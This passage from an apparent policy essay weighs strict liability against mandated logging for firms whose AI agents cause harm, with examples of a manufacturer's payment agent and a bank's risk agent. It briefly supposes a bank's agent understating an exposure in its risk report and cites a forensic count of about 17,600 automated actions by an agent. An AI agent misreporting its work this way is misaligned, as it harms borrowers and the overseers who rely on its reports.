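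A gateway that checks each payment can also log it, so a firm can get both kinds of protection from the same software. If the manufacturer could afford only one, the limit on accounts would be the better purchase.

### Strict liability without prescribed logs

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if the firm was careful. Firms would not be required to keep particular logs, and each could choose the cheapest way to avoid harm. If logging costs the manufacturer €5,000 a year and saves it €8,000 in compensation, it will keep logs without a regulator's order. If logging saves only €3,000, the firm can spend the money on better limits instead. This flexibility is valuable while the technical standards for agents' logs are still changing, because a detailed rule could soon be out of date.

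The injured party still has to show that the firm's agent caused the harm. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis, which counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A small supplier or a mortgage applicant would usually have to depend on the firm's records, and a firm that expects those records to be used against it has a reason not to keep them. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by having courts presume that the agent caused the harm if the firm cannot produce an adequate record, though courts would have to decide what counts as adequate.

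Liability works poorly where nobody can identify a victim or the firm cannot pay. If a bank's agent understates an exposure, nobody may have grounds to sue until the borrower fails, and by then the bank may have failed too. Strict liability therefore works much better for the manufacturer's payment than for the bank's risk report.
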